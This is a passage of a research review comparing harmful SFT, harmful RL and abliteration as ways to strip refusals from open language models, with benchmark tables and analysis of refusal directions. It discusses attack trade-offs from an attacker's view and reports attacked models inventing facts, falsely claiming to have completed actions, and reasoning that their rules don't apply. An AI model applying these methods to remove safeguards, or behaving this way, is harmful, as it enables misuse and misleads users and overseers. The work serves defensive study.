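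The researchers ran SFT at three learning rates, which set how far each update moves the weights. The lowest matched the RL rate. They used GRPO for the main comparison and repeated the RL attack with three other algorithms (PPO, RLOO and REINFORCE++), which differ mainly in what they compare each response's reward with.

The classifier BeaverDam-7B then labeled the attacked models' answers to HarmBench and StrongREJECT as safe or unsafe. The ability column below is the average score on GSM8K, a harder mathematics test called MATH, and MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge of 14 subjects. WMDP-Evil is the group's own test of hazardous knowledge.

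| Model | Training | Unsafe answers, StrongREJECT | Ability | WMDP-Evil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | none | 9.3% | 63.8% | 16.5% |
| | SFT, lowest rate | 32.9% | 59.7% | 42.0% |
| | SFT, middle rate | 65.2% | 40.1% | 42.3% |
| | SFT, highest rate | 64.5% | 39.5% | 36.2% |
| | RL | 72.5% | 62.2% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 5.8% | 72.3% | 15.0% |
| | SFT, lowest rate | 30.0% | 71.8% | 30.4% |
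| | SFT, middle rate | 65.5% | 47.9% | 52.1% |
| | SFT, highest rate | 68.1% | 49.3% | 11.8% |
| | RL | 78.6% | 72.9% | 65.3% |
| Ministral-8B | none | 20.1% | 55.9% | 14.6% |
| | SFT, lowest rate | 69.0% | 54.0% | 29.8% |
| | SFT, middle rate | 64.9% | 49.2% | 24.2% |
| | SFT, highest rate | 70.9% | 35.6% | 25.2% |
| | RL | 83.7% | 56.3% | 50.1% |

Harmful RL produced more unsafe answers than any SFT run on the same model, including on HarmBench. Feng and colleagues conclude that SFT faces a strict trade-off between removing refusals and preserving the model's abilities, and that RL avoids it. At the lowest learning rate, SFT preserved most of the Qwen models' abilities, but about two-thirds of their answers to StrongREJECT were still safe. Higher rates removed more refusals but damaged the models' abilities much more.

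Ministral fits this pattern less well. SFT at the lowest rate was already about as effective as at the higher rates, and it lowered the model's average ability by less than two points. RL still did better on both measures, but the tradeoff between compliance and ability was much smaller than for the Qwen models.

### What the two headline figures mean

Feng and colleagues report that, compared with SFT, harmful RL had a "25.2% smaller performance drop" on ordinary tasks and a 50.1% improvement on WMDP-Evil. They don't say how they calculated either figure, but both can be reproduced from the scores by using SFT's results at the middle learning rate.

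The 50.1% is the average relative difference on WMDP-Evil, where the RL models scored 18%, 25% and 107% higher than the SFT models. In percentage points, the gaps were 7.7, 13.3 and 25.9, an average of 15.6. Ministral accounts for most of the relative figure because its SFT score was so low.

The 25.2% is the difference between two relative losses. For each ordinary test, the loss is

$$\frac{\text{score before} - \text{score after}}{\text{score before}}.$$

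Across the three tests, the three models lost an average of 25.5% of their original score after SFT and 0.4% after RL, a gap of about 25.2 percentage points. The paper's wording understates this result, because a 25.2% smaller drop would mean that RL did about three-quarters as much damage as SFT, when it did almost none.

Both figures also depend on the choice of SFT run. At the lowest learning rate, SFT's average loss was only 3.9%, but it left most of the Qwen models' refusals in place. Against SFT's best score on each model, RL's advantage on WMDP-Evil falls to about 37%, or 14 points.

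The advantage was smaller again when the researchers trained only a low-rank adapter on Qwen2.5-7B instead of all its weights. RL then scored 55.0% on WMDP-Evil and the better SFT run 50.9%. RL kept its lead in ordinary ability, scoring 87.8% on GSM8K against 49.6% for SFT.

### What WMDP-Evil measures

The original WMDP is a multiple-choice test of specialist knowledge that could help someone cause harm with biology, chemistry or computers. Many of its questions are neutrally worded, so a safety-trained model has no obvious reason to refuse them. Feng and colleagues used a language model to rewrite the questions so that the user states a malicious purpose but the correct answer stays the same. They kept only the questions that OpenAI's moderation service flagged as harmful.

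A score on WMDP-Evil therefore depends on both knowledge and willingness to answer. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The untouched models scored only 15% to 16%, presumably because they refused many questions. Scores tripled or quadrupled after harmful RL. As in the earlier attacks, much of that increase must come from the loss of refusals rather than new knowledge. Comparing these scores with the untouched models' results on the original wording would show how much of their knowledge each attack left usable.

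After SFT at the highest rate, Qwen2.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 68% of StrongREJECT but scored only 11.8% on WMDP-Evil, the lowest score in the table and less than half of what guessing would achieve. A model that willingly chose an option every time would be very unlikely to do so badly. Qwen2.5-7B probably often failed to give a usable choice, so the test also measures whether a model can still follow the format of a question.

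This makes the results a weaker measure of dangerous expertise than the benchmark's name suggests. Picking the right option out of four is also much easier than guiding someone through a procedure. But WMDP-Evil has an answer key, so a confident but wrong answer gets no credit. RL beat every SFT run on all three models on this stricter measure.

### Ordinary abilities after each attack

Kabir and Tiganj ran a wider set of ability tests on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used 64 AIR-Bench requests for both SFT and RL and included abliteration as a third method. All three attacks scored near the top of the harmfulness scale on AdvBench and HEx-PHI.

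| Model | Test | Before | Harmful SFT | Harmful RL | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.8% | 74.6% | 83.7% | 84.7% |
| | HumanEval (programming) | 85.4% | 71.3% | 84.1% | 84.8% |
| | IFEval (following instructions) | 68.9% | 24.9% | 66.8% | 69.5% |
| | ARC-Easy (school science) | 55.4% | 58.5% | 57.4% | 54.8% |
| | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 62.9% | 45.9% | 60.0% | 60.2% |
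| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 76.9% | 2.4% | 77.5% | 77.0% |
| | HumanEval | 68.3% | 0.0% | 68.9% | 66.5% |
| | IFEval | 60.3% | 23.6% | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| | ARC-Easy | 73.9% | 42.4% | 69.7% | 74.2% |
| | TruthfulQA | 55.0% | 41.4% | 45.0% | 50.8% |

After SFT, Llama solved no programming problems and almost no mathematics problems. A model can score this low while still having the skill if it no longer presents its answers properly. ARC-Easy helps to rule out poor presentation as the whole explanation, because the researchers scored it by the probability the model gave to each option, with no written answer needed. Llama's score there fell by more than 31 points, so SFT had also damaged the model's knowledge or its ability to use it.

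The damage to Qwen was much more selective. Its ability to follow explicit instructions collapsed, but it lost only 9 points in mathematics and gained 3 on ARC-Easy.

Harmful RL left nearly all of Qwen's scores close to where they started. On Llama, it preserved mathematics and programming scores, but TruthfulQA fell by 10 points and BBQ, a test of social bias, fell from 64.1% to 49.1%. Abliteration did less damage on both tests. Judging by GSM8K alone would therefore overstate how much capability RL preserves.

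### Whether the harmful answers were valid

Kabir and Tiganj measured verified harmful success using HarmBench and part of BabyBLUE, a 2025 benchmark designed to detect hallucinations by jailbroken models. They used the benchmarks' own procedures to judge whether each answer complied with the request and whether it was valid. Verified success is the product of the two rates before it in the table.

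| Model | Training | Complied | Valid among compliant answers | Verified harmful success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 23.6% | 84.0% | 19.8% |
| | SFT | 67.3% | 80.2% | 54.0% |
| | RL | 74.4% | 75.5% | 56.2% |
| | Abliteration | 68.7% | 78.3% | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 23.3% | 93.3% | 21.8% |
| | SFT | 46.0% | 67.1% | 30.9% |
| | RL | 80.7% | 82.4% | 66.4% |
| | Abliteration | 77.6% | 77.4% | 60.0% |

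The three attacks performed almost equally well on Qwen. RL led SFT by 2.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. The RL model complied more often, but a smaller share of its compliant answers were valid.

On Llama, RL's verified success rate was more than twice SFT's, mainly because the SFT model complied less often. SFT's verified success rate would have been about 54% if it had matched only RL's compliance rate, and 38% if it had matched only RL's validity rate.

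The low compliance is surprising because the same SFT model had scored about 4.9 out of 5 for harmfulness on AdvBench. The two tests use different requests and evaluators, so their results can differ. The SFT model can also no longer do simple arithmetic, and it may write text that sounds harmful to a general-purpose judge but fails a check on whether it carries out the request. The attacks were matched in harmfulness only on AdvBench.

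These validity checks are automatic, and nobody tried out the instructions. They still show why compliance is a poor measure of how usable a model's harmful answers are. On Llama, harmful SFT doubled the compliance rate but raised verified success by only 9 points.

The models were bad at recognising what they didn't know after either SFT or RL. On a test that asks about things that don't exist, Llama accepted the false premise 16% of the time before the attacks, 98% after SFT and 97% after RL. Qwen's rate rose from 61% to 97% after SFT and 99% after RL. By this measure, SFT caused the problem too, although Kabir and Tiganj present it as a side effect of harmful RL. Abliteration lowered the rate to 12.5% on Llama and raised it to 75.5% on Qwen.

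### Whether SFT had a fair chance

Kabir and Tiganj set the learning rate for SFT 100 times higher than for RL, and they didn't match the number of updates. They acknowledge that some of SFT's extra damage may come from these differences rather than imitation itself. Equal learning rates wouldn't isolate the effect of imitation, because the two loss functions can produce updates of very different sizes. In the TokenBuncher experiments, SFT at RL's learning rate was too weak to remove most of the Qwen models' refusals.

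A better test is to run SFT in many ways and see whether any run matches RL on both compliance and ability. Feng and colleagues partly do this by trying three learning rates, and they say RL surpasses SFT's Pareto frontier, the best combinations of compliance and ability that SFT can reach. Three runs per model can't establish where that frontier lies, since the number of examples, the length of training and the quality of the answers also affect the result.

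The comparison also depends on when SFT stops. Kabir and Tiganj found that stopping SFT early produced a model noticeably less compliant than RL did, while training long enough to approach RL's compliance damaged the model more. They reported results for the SFT models trained longer so that all the attacks would be about equally harmful. That is reasonable for studying how equally compliant models differ, but an attacker might prefer a model that complies somewhat less often and can still do arithmetic.

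Giving SFT as much compute as RL may also have put it at a disadvantage. Ten examples had been enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, but Feng and colleagues trained their models on 4,000 pairs for two passes, which took roughly as long as RL. An attacker using SFT has no reason to continue once the refusals are gone, and training past that point can damage the model further.

Three studies attacked Qwen2.5-7B with SFT, and the damage to its capabilities depended heavily on the training recipe. Liu and colleagues trained it on 64 examples, and its average accuracy hardly changed. Kabir and Tiganj also used 64 examples, and its GSM8K score fell by 9 points. In the TokenBuncher experiments, SFT at the middle learning rate cut its GSM8K score from 89.4% to 33.2%. Harmful SFT therefore doesn't always do serious damage to this model's mathematical ability.

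In TokenBuncher, SFT lowered the model's GSM8K score by 56 points but its score on the harder MATH test by only 9, from 70.4% to 61.0%. As with Llama-3 in HarmRLVR, this mismatch suggests that the model hadn't simply lost its mathematical ability. The answers in BeaverTails may have taught it a style that suits GSM8K badly, such as replying without working through the steps. Some of the apparent damage from SFT may therefore come from the particular set of answers the model copied.

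Some of the differences may also be due to chance. Kabir and Tiganj didn't repeat their training runs with different random seeds, and Feng and colleagues fixed the seed for SFT. Feng and colleagues did test four RL algorithms, each in a separate run, which provides a partial check. On WMDP-Evil, StrongREJECT and HarmBench, every algorithm beat the best SFT run on every model, except that PPO produced 42.8% unsafe answers on HarmBench with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 44.0% for the best SFT run. A lucky GRPO run is therefore unlikely to explain RL's lead in compliance. The same check isn't possible for ordinary abilities, which the paper reports only for the GRPO attacks.

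The evaluators may also bias the comparison towards RL. Kabir and Tiganj followed the HarmRLVR design, which measures harm in similar ways in the reward and the test, and they concede that the judge supplying the reward may make systematic errors. Feng and colleagues trained against one harmfulness classifier and tested with another. In extreme cases, they observed that a model learned responses that the reward classifier scored highly but people considered harmless.

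To reduce this risk, Feng and colleagues added a much larger judge, Llama-3.1-70B, which scored answers from 0 to 10. It rated the RL models between 0.8 and 1.8 points above the best SFT run. The two tests that check answers for correctness or validity are more independent of the reward. RL also does better on them, although its margin on Qwen in Kabir and Tiganj's test is tiny.

None of the models in these direct comparisons has more than 8 billion parameters. Feng and colleagues also attacked a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, but only with RL, which raised unsafe answers on StrongREJECT from 1.0% to 78.9%. This shows that the attack works on a somewhat larger model, but not how SFT would have compared.

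### SFT against abliteration

*Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) provides a check on the claim that SFT damages models, although it doesn't include reinforcement learning. It compares abliteration with jailbreak-tuning, a form of SFT that pairs harmful answers with jailbreak prompts, on three ordinary chat models and three reasoning models of 4 to 14 billion parameters.

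Jailbreak-tuning reduced refusals more on three of the six models and abliteration on the other three, but the methods differed much more in how they affected the models' other abilities. Averaged over seven tests of general ability, the models lost 13.4% of their original scores after jailbreak-tuning and 2.2% after abliteration. The share of their summaries of council meeting discussions that contained factual errors rose by an average of 41 percentage points after jailbreak-tuning and fell by about 2 after abliteration.

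Halloran also asked the models for help with cyberattacks. For three of the six models, the jailbreak-tuned version gave useful help less often than the original, even though it refused fewer harmful requests on StrongREJECT. One reasoning model's rate of useful help fell from 80.5% to 60.1%. Abliteration raised the rate for all six models, but by less than 4 percentage points for most of them.

This agrees with Kabir and Tiganj's finding that SFT can make a model more willing and less useful. But Halloran tested only one SFT recipe, and it was unusual. Nearly all its training data was harmless book passages rather than harmful examples. Several rounds of training to continue book passages could weaken an assistant's ability to follow instructions even without any harmful answers.

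Still, instruction-following got much worse under two very different recipes. Llama-3.1-8B's IFEval score fell from 79.9% to 30.9% in Halloran's study and from 60.3% to 23.6% in Kabir and Tiganj's, which used no book passages. Abliteration barely changed the score in either study.

In Kabir and Tiganj's tests, abliteration preserved Llama's abilities at least as well as RL did on most measures, so RL is not the only attack that keeps a model competent. Neither method makes the model copy text from elsewhere, which fits the earlier finding that forgetting depends largely on where the training responses come from.

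### Results by measure

Harmful RL has a consistent but moderate lead over SFT in compliance. In the TokenBuncher experiments, its rate of unsafe answers was 7 to 13 percentage points higher than that of the best SFT run on each model on StrongREJECT, and 1 to 13 points higher on HarmBench. The average gap in HarmRLVR is similar, at 11 points. Kabir and Tiganj's validity test shows a much larger compliance gap of 35 points on Llama, but the SFT model in that comparison had lost most of its other abilities.

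**Retained ability.** RL is the safer choice for an attacker who wants the model to stay capable, because in these studies it seldom reduced ability much and SFT often did. The size of the advantage is uncertain. On Qwen2.5-7B, it ranged from almost nothing in HarmRLVR to 25 points of average ability in the TokenBuncher experiments.

The evidence also favours RL on valid harmful output, but it is more limited. RL leads SFT substantially on WMDP-Evil for three models, though the test is multiple-choice. On verified harmful success, RL is well ahead of SFT on one model and level with it on the other. Neither study included expert judgements of whether the answers would give someone real help.

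RL's clearest advantage is that it needs no example answers, and this holds however well the SFT baseline is tuned. The judge may still depend on such answers. Feng and colleagues used a reward classifier that had been trained on a large collection of safe and unsafe answers, so harmful examples contributed to the attack even though the attacker didn't have to supply them. Kabir and Tiganj instead used a general-purpose language model as the judge.

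**Compute.** SFT can take much less compute than RL, since it needs no judge and doesn't have to generate responses during training. In the TokenBuncher experiments, the RL attack required roughly 13,000 sampled and scored responses per model. Both methods still took little compute on models this small, with RL using 1.3 to 1.8 GPU-hours and SFT 1.0 to 1.8. Another way to get an assistant without refusals would be to turn a base model into an instruction-following one, for which Feng and colleagues list 500 to 2,560 GPU-hours.

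At these prices, an attacker is unlikely to choose a method based on compute costs. Someone who already has good answers can remove most refusals with a short SFT run, though this may weaken the model's abilities. RL matters most to someone who can't write the answers or judge their quality, but that person would also have trouble noticing when the resulting model is wrong.

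## What changes inside the model

Harmful SFT, harmful RL and abliteration can all make a model comply with nearly every harmful request, although they damage its other abilities to different degrees. An attacked model may no longer recognise the requests as harmful, or it may recognise the harm and comply anyway. If it still recognises harm, a monitor could detect this from its activations, and a small correction might be enough to restore refusals. Otherwise, a developer would have to teach the model again what counts as harmful.

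### The refusal direction and the recognition of harm

The refusal direction, which abliteration erases, is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless instructions. Arditi and colleagues calculated a candidate at every layer and at several token positions, then kept the one that best switched refusal on and off without changing much else. With $\hat r$ as the same direction scaled to length one, they erased it from an activation *x* by subtracting the part of *x* that lies along it:

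$$x' = x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r.$$

Erasing or adding the direction controlled refusal in models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

A safety-trained model refuses the harmful instructions and answers the harmless ones, so the two sets differ both in harmfulness and in how the model is about to respond. The difference in averages alone therefore can't show whether the direction represents the recognition of harm, the decision to refuse, or some of each.

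Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished models' representations of harmfulness and refusal by studying the models' mistakes. They collected harmful requests that three small Llama and Qwen chat models answered, and harmless requests that the models refused. They then compared activations at two points: the last token of the user's request, and the last token of the fixed formatting that follows it, just before the model begins its answer.

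At the end of the request, the activations grouped mostly by harmfulness, so those for a harmful request that the model answered still resembled those for other harmful requests. At the end of the formatting that follows the request, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. Zhao and colleagues therefore calculated a harmfulness direction at the first point and a refusal direction at the second. On Llama-2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

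To test whether the harmfulness and refusal directions have different functions, researchers asked models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Adding the harmfulness direction while a model processed a harmless request changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". If the refusal direction represented the model's judgement of harm, adding it should also have changed the answer to "Certainly".

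This is good evidence that the first direction affects judgement, but weaker evidence that the second, the refusal direction, doesn't, because "No" is also a word used to refuse. The refusal direction might push a model towards saying "No" strongly enough to hide a change in its judgement. However, subtracting the refusal direction on harmful requests also didn't change the models' judgement that the requests were harmful.

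Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned a model on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The model began to accept harmful requests it hadn't seen in training, but its activations at the end of those requests lay almost as close to the harmful group as before. By this measure, harmful SFT barely changed the model's recognition of harm. The study didn't test harmful RL.

### How attacked models judge harmful requests

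Kabir and Tiganj tested whether Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B still recognized harmful requests after harmful SFT, harmful RL and abliteration had brought the models close to the maximum harmfulness score. Instead of having each model answer requests from AdvBench and HEx-PHI, they asked it to judge how far each request violated policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how much usable harmful guidance it asked for.

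On all three questions, the RL models gave about the same ratings as the original models, while the SFT models' ratings fell sharply. Abliteration lowered the ratings somewhat on Qwen and left them near the top of the scale on Llama. The RL models therefore complied, when asked directly, with requests that they still classified as ones an assistant should refuse.

The SFT result is harder to interpret. The researchers assigned a letter to each possible rating and inferred the model's judgement from the probabilities it gave those letters. This avoids penalising a model for untidy answers, but the model still has to match letters to ratings, and harmful SFT had badly damaged both models' ability to follow instructions. On a ten-point scale, a model that spread its probability evenly over the letters would average 5.5, which would look like weaker recognition of harm even if the model had only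 failed to follow the rating instructions.

The letters may also affect models that can use them properly. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, argues that having to answer with a letter itself suppresses refusal. A probe that requires a letter can therefore put a model in an unusual state, and the ratings the model gives may not reflect what happens when it writes a full answer.

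Ordinary tests of moral judgement give a partial check because their questions aren't about the model's own policy. In ToxiGen, the model judges whether statements about minority groups are hateful. In one part of the ETHICS benchmark, it judges whether everyday actions are wrong, and in another, which character traits a described person shows.

| Model | Test | Before | Harmful SFT | Harmful RL | Abliteration |
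|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | ToxiGen | 83.4% | 58.7% | 82.9% | 68.4% |
| | ETHICS, everyday actions | 72.3% | 55.1% | 72.7% | 68.1% |
| | ETHICS, character traits | 92.2% | 80.1% | 92.2% | 91.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ToxiGen | 84.9% | 43.2% | 76.0% | 83.0% |
| | ETHICS, everyday actions | 70.8% | 52.2% | 62.1% | 66.9% |
| | ETHICS, character traits | 87.0% | 35.2% | 70.2% | 87.4% |

On Qwen, these scores agree with the self-audit that harmful RL left moral judgement intact and SFT damaged it. On Llama, RL lowered the scores by 9 to 17 points. Llama's judgement of flagrantly harmful requests may have stayed intact while its judgement of less obvious cases got worse.

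Zhao and colleagues' result for SFT and this one could both be true, because a model could still represent harm internally but be unable to report it. The two studies also used different training answers. Zhao and colleagues generated theirs with the models they later trained, after steering those models away from refusal. Research on forgetting suggests that training on such answers changes a model less than training on text from elsewhere, so their version of SFT may have changed the models unusually little.

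A model can recognise a harmful request and still be wrong about how it would respond. When Kabir and Tiganj asked the attacked Qwen models about their own behaviour, the models generally rated themselves very likely to refuse harmful requests. Asking a model about its own safety would therefore be a poor way to tell whether someone has attacked it.

### Reminding the model of safety

If an RL model still recognises harm, prompting it to use that recognition might bring refusals back. To test this, Kabir and Tiganj added an instruction to each AdvBench request that told the model to consider, before answering, whether the request was unsafe and whether a safe assistant should refuse it. They left the weights unchanged and scored the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5.

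| Model | Attack | Direct request | With reflection | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful RL | 5.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| | Harmful SFT | 4.8 | 4.1 | 0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful RL | 5.00 | 2.70 | 2.30 |
| | Harmful SFT | 4.9 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

The RL version of Qwen had a mean score of 1.00, the lowest possible, so essentially every response had gone from full compliance to refusal. The SFT version still complied most of the time.

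Kabir and Tiganj conclude that SFT models have "negligible sensitivity" to reflection. This is fair for Qwen but wrong for Llama, where the SFT model's harmfulness score fell slightly further than the RL model's and ended lower. The RL version of Llama only partly recovered. If all its answers scored either 1 or 5, about 42% would still have been fully harmful.

The fall in the SFT version of Llama's score may not mean that refusals returned, though. That model could no longer do simple arithmetic or follow most explicit instructions, so the longer, more complicated prompt may have confused it, and useless answers would also score low. Counting refusals and incoherent answers separately would show which explanation is right. The RL models, by contrast, could still follow instructions, and the reflection instruction hints heavily at refusing, so some of their response could come from following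 that hint.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems, while penalising it for complying with the same requests in plain form. The share of rewritten requests that got a seriously harmful answer rose from 8% to 82%. The researchers ran the same training on copies of the model that they had first taught to follow a written constitution, which included a rule against helping anyone cause serious harm. Those copies learned more slowly but ended up giving seriously harmful answers at about the same rate.

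Because gpt-oss-20b reasons before it answers, the researchers could read how it dealt with the conflict. In the constitution-trained models, 92% of the harmful answers followed reasoning that the rules didn't apply, for example because a weapon was only a small one. In the model without that training, the figure was 34%, and its reasoning often treated the request as a standard optimisation problem. Reasoning that a rule doesn't apply at least connects the rule with the request. The model without constitution training may often have failed to recognise the harm, which the mathematical disguise would have made easier to miss.

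Reminding the models of their constitution, either in their instructions or at the start of their reasoning, didn't bring the harmfulness rate anywhere near its earlier level. Khursheed and colleagues studied a different model, disguised requests and a reward that applied only to the disguised form, any of which could explain the contrast with Qwen. The reminders also differed, since Kabir and Tiganj's instruction is about the particular request, whereas a model reminded of general rules can argue that they don't cover the case.

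### How far the internal geometry moves

Kabir and Tiganj also compared activations before and after each attack, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. Individual activation values in two models needn't correspond, so they compared how close the prompts' activations are to one another within each model. If two prompts are close together and a third is far away in one model, the same should be true in a similar model.

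They measured this in two ways. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) calculates the distance between every pair of prompts in each model and compares the two sets of distances. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) works on the activations themselves. If the rows of *X* and *Y* are the two models' activations for the same prompts, with the average subtracted, linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

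where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It equals 1 when the two arrangements are identical apart from rotation and overall scale.

The RL models stayed closest to the original by both measures, and the SFT models moved furthest from it. The RL models differed from the original mainly in the later layers. Abliterated Qwen resembled the RL version, but abliterated Llama began to diverge in much earlier layers.

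This pattern would fit an attack that changes how the model responds to a request but not how it interprets the request. It would also appear if the SFT runs had changed the weights more, and Kabir and Tiganj acknowledge that their mismatched training settings may have contributed. Overall similarity also doesn't show which features survived. Because the 256 prompts differ in subject, length and style, a model could lose its recognition of harm while its arrangement of the prompts stayed much the same.

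### Restoring the refusal direction

The repair test is more informative because it intervenes in the model and observes whether refusals return. Kabir and Tiganj took the refusal direction *v* from the original model and measured how strongly each model's activations expressed it for a given prompt. They then moved the attacked model's activation *h* along that direction towards the original level:

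$$h' = h + \lambda\,(\alpha_{\text{original}} - \alpha_{\text{attacked}})\,v.$$

Each α is the strength of the direction *v* in the corresponding model. With λ = 1, the attacked model gets the original strength, and everything at right angles to *v* stays the same. The researchers tried several layers and values of λ, and used random directions as a control.

| Attack | Refusal signal left after the attack | Effect of restoring it |
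|---|---|---|
| Abliteration | almost none | strong recovery of refusals |
| Harmful RL | much more than after SFT | partial recovery |
| Harmful SFT | much less than after RL | essentially no recovery |

The result for abliteration follows from how the method works. It removes the signal but does not change how later layers respond to it, so refusals return when someone restores the signal.

Harmful RL left much of the signal in place, but the model still complied, so a missing signal can't be the whole explanation. The later layers probably also respond to the signal differently. That would explain the partial recovery, since restoring the signal doesn't change how those layers respond to it. It also fits the finding that the RL models diverged mainly in later layers.

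The failure to repair the SFT models doesn't prove that their refusal mechanism was gone. SFT may have moved it to another direction, where a patch based on the original model would miss it. Refusal may also involve more than one direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes work by Wollschläger and others that found cones of directions, any of which could control refusal. The test is also a diagnostic rather than a practical repair, because it requires the original model's activations for every prompt, and anyone who has the original model could use that model instead.

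### Contrary evidence from Microsoft

In their study of training on one request, Russinovich and colleagues found that harmful RL changed how a model judges harm. They asked Google's Gemma-3-12B to rate 100 requests from Sorry-Bench from 0 (harmless) to 9 (extremely harmful), before and after the attack. They calculated each rating as the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. The mean rating fell from 7.97 to 5.96. Ratings fell for 93% of the requests and rose for 3%.

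They describe this as a shift in the model's internal perception of harm, but a rating is an output, and training can change how a model reports a judgement without changing the judgement. Greater uncertainty could also explain part of the fall, because spreading probability over more digits moves the rating towards 4.5, the middle of the scale. Even so, a shift in 93% of requests is hard to dismiss. The attacked model still rated the average request well into the upper half of the scale, so its recognition of harm had weakened but not disappeared.

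A second experiment examined activations, this time in Gemma-2-9B. The researchers estimated a refusal subspace of four directions, rather than a single refusal direction, in the model before and after the attack. The average angle between the two subspaces was 29.2°, on a scale from 0° (identical) to 90° (orthogonal). They then tested the effect of each subspace by removing it or swapping it for the other while the model responded to 42 harmful requests.

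| Intervention | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Remove the original refusal subspace | 28.6% |
| Remove the subspace found after the attack | 61.9% |
| Replace the original subspace with the one found after the attack | 47.6% |

The subspace found after the attack still affects refusal. Removing it prevented some refusals, and putting it in place of the original subspace restored some. Both effects were weaker than with the original, so the two subspaces overlap but are not identical.

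Russinovich and colleagues call the 29° rotation significant, but the two subspaces still overlap considerably. In a model with thousands of dimensions, unrelated subspaces of this size would be almost at right angles. Some of the 29° could also be estimation error, because the researchers calculated each subspace from only 162 prompts. Comparing two estimates from the unattacked model, made with different prompts, would show how much of it is error. The experiment is compatible with Kabir and Tiganj's finding that RL leaves much of the refusal signal in place.

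### Why the harm ratings disagree

The two studies conflict on whether RL changes a model's judgement. Kabir and Tiganj found that it left Qwen's and Llama's ratings almost unchanged, while Russinovich and colleagues found that it lowered Gemma's by two points. Only Russinovich and colleagues used a KL penalty, but this is unlikely to explain the difference. The penalty holds a model near its starting point, so it should have made the change in Gemma smaller.

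The choice of requests is a more plausible explanation. AdvBench and HEx-PHI consist mostly of flagrantly harmful requests, which a model can still rate near the maximum even if it has become more lenient. Sorry-Bench includes milder categories, such as medical and financial advice, where that leniency would show. Llama's lower scores on the moral-judgement tests also support this explanation.

The questions also differ in what they measure. Asking whether a request violates policy, or whether a safe assistant should refuse it, tests knowledge of rules, which a model can retain after it stops following them. Asking how harmful the request is comes closer to testing the model's own assessment. Training that rewards compliance could plausibly change answers about harmfulness more than answers about rules.

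The rewards may matter too. Both judges gave higher scores to more harmful compliance, but Microsoft's also scored detail and how directly the response addressed the request. Gemma may also respond differently from Qwen and Llama, just as those two differ from each other on several of these tests. Nobody has tested both sets of models on both sets of questions, which would separate most of these explanations with fairly little effort.

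### A small change in output with a large effect

Liu and colleagues measured how far the HarmRLVR attack moved Llama-3-8B's distribution of responses from that of the original model. On harmful requests, the KL divergence was 0.03 after RL and 0.18 after SFT. On ordinary conversation, it was 0.02 after RL and 0.13 after SFT. They conclude that RL adjusts safety-related behaviour precisely, without extensively reorganising the model's internal representations.

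A divergence of 0.03 seems too small for a model that went from 1.8% to 96.9% fully harmful answers. The divergence between two distributions of responses can't be smaller than the divergence between their rates on any yes-or-no property of those responses. For these two rates, it is

$$0.969\,\ln\frac{0.969}{0.018} + 0.031\,\ln\frac{0.031}{0.982} \approx 3.8.$$

If the test results reflect how often each model would comply, the divergence over whole responses must be at least 3.8, so the published figure is presumably an average per token. A divergence of 3.8 over a response of about 125 tokens averages 0.03 per token. An average this low is compatible with a very large change at a few tokens and almost none at the rest. That pattern would match Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mostly affects how a response begins.

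Liu and colleagues also measured entropy, the variety of the responses a model might give. Entropy on harmful requests rose from 2.63 to 2.96 after SFT and 3.15 after RL, as expected when varied answers replace stock refusals. It also rose on ordinary prompts, so the attack had some effect outside harmful requests.

Their third analysis mapped what they call the safety landscape. They shifted the model's weights by different amounts along two random directions and measured the attack success rate at each point. The original model sat in a basin, a region where nearby versions also refused. SFT shrank the basin, and RL almost eliminated it.

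Liu and colleagues interpret this as a near-complete collapse of the model's safety mechanisms, which seems to contradict Kabir and Tiganj's claim that RL preserves safety judgements. But the landscape measures only whether a model complies. The model could still recognise harm even though small random changes to its weights don't restore refusals. The landscape also covers only a flat slice of a space with billions of dimensions, and changes in other directions could restore refusals.

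Liu and colleagues report that in the reasoning models they attacked, the chain of thought was empty after SFT, while after RL it no longer mentioned ethics and was mostly about how to answer. A model's activations might still represent a request as harmful even if its chain of thought contains no sign of this, particularly after training that reinforces every token of a successful response, including the reasoning. A developer who monitors the reasoning for signs of concern could then miss the representation of harm in the activations.

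### Claims to have done the impossible

Harmful RL can also remove a model's willingness to admit that it can't do something. Kabir and Tiganj's RL models invented facts and falsely claimed to have completed actions, which the researchers call capability-blind compliance. To see whether they could undo it, they trained the models further, rewarding them for acknowledging when they couldn't fulfil a request. They then repeated the HalluLens benchmark's test of how often a model accepts that invented things exist.

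| Model | Before | Harmful SFT | Abliteration | Harmful RL | Harmful RL, then further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.8% | 96.8% | 75.5% | 98.8% | 78.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% | 98.3% | 12.5% | 97.0% | 2.0% |

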